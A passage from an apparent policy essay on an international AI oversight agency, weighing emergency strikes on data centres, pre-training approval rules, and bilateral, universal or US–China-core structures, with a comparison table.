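In extreme cases, the draft also lets a single state take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. The state should try other measures first if there is time, and must publish its reasons when it is safe. Other members agree not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. But the council decides by consensus, so it seems the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Permitting such attacks seems dangerous in an agreement between two nuclear powers. Either might attack in an emergency anyway, but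 the charter does not have to commit the other to accepting the attack.

An emergency pause can stop a run or preserve evidence, but it cannot retrieve a model that someone has already copied. This is another reason to apply the strictest approval rule before training begins.

### Three possible structures

The agency could be a bilateral body, a universal organization, or a two-power core within a wider membership. The table compares how each would handle the main tasks.

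| Task | Bilateral body alone | Universal agency | Two-power core within a wider membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting work | Needs only two governments | Needs broad agreement on a charter | The core can start while others join |
| Limiting American and Chinese training | Both must accept each limit | Either could lose a vote and ignore it | Both must accept each limit, and looser limits also need the board |
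| Inspecting other countries | Needs each country's separate consent | Members accept inspections when they join | The same, with both powers supplying intelligence |
| Finding a violation | Impossible if the accused must agree | Possible by vote | Possible by vote, with penalties left to governments |
| Surviving a US–China quarrel | Work largely stops | Work continues, perhaps without either power | The core stalls, but other inspections and reports continue |

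A bilateral body is the easiest to create and would suit alerts, urgent meetings and exchanges of test methods. It would work less well if AI development spread to more countries. Barnett thinks the two powers could currently bring their allies into an agreement, but expects this to become harder as more countries build advanced AI or stop aligning with either power.

A universal agency would have more authority in third countries than a bilateral one, but its founders might have to accept weak rules to attract everyone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the multilateral option as a treaty modelled on those for nuclear or chemical weapons, with inspectors who can visit any member. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) identifies the trade-off between wide membership and strong rules in China's proposals, which emphasize openness to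 every sovereign state over shared values.

The mixed structure seems best for an agency that sets limits. It resembles the old Geneva disarmament committee with its two co-chairs, except that other members would have some decisions of their own. Those members could also help the two powers deal with each other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technically capable middle powers can mediate and certify when the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims. Beijing might accept an inspector from such a country more readily than an American one, and Washington might prefer one to a Chinese inspector.

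The core could begin before the wider agency exists. Scher and colleagues outline a path that starts with a joint declaration, then adds secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports and advance notice of large training runs. None of these steps requires a council or a cap. Other countries should join the drafting before the first binding limit is set, while they can still change the terms.

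The main difficulty would be deciding which questions belong to the core. Washington or Beijing could call almost any decision a matter of national security and claim a veto over it. The drafters could reduce this risk by listing the core's responsibilities in the charter and giving everything else to the board. Additions to the list would need the consent of the board, Washington and Beijing.
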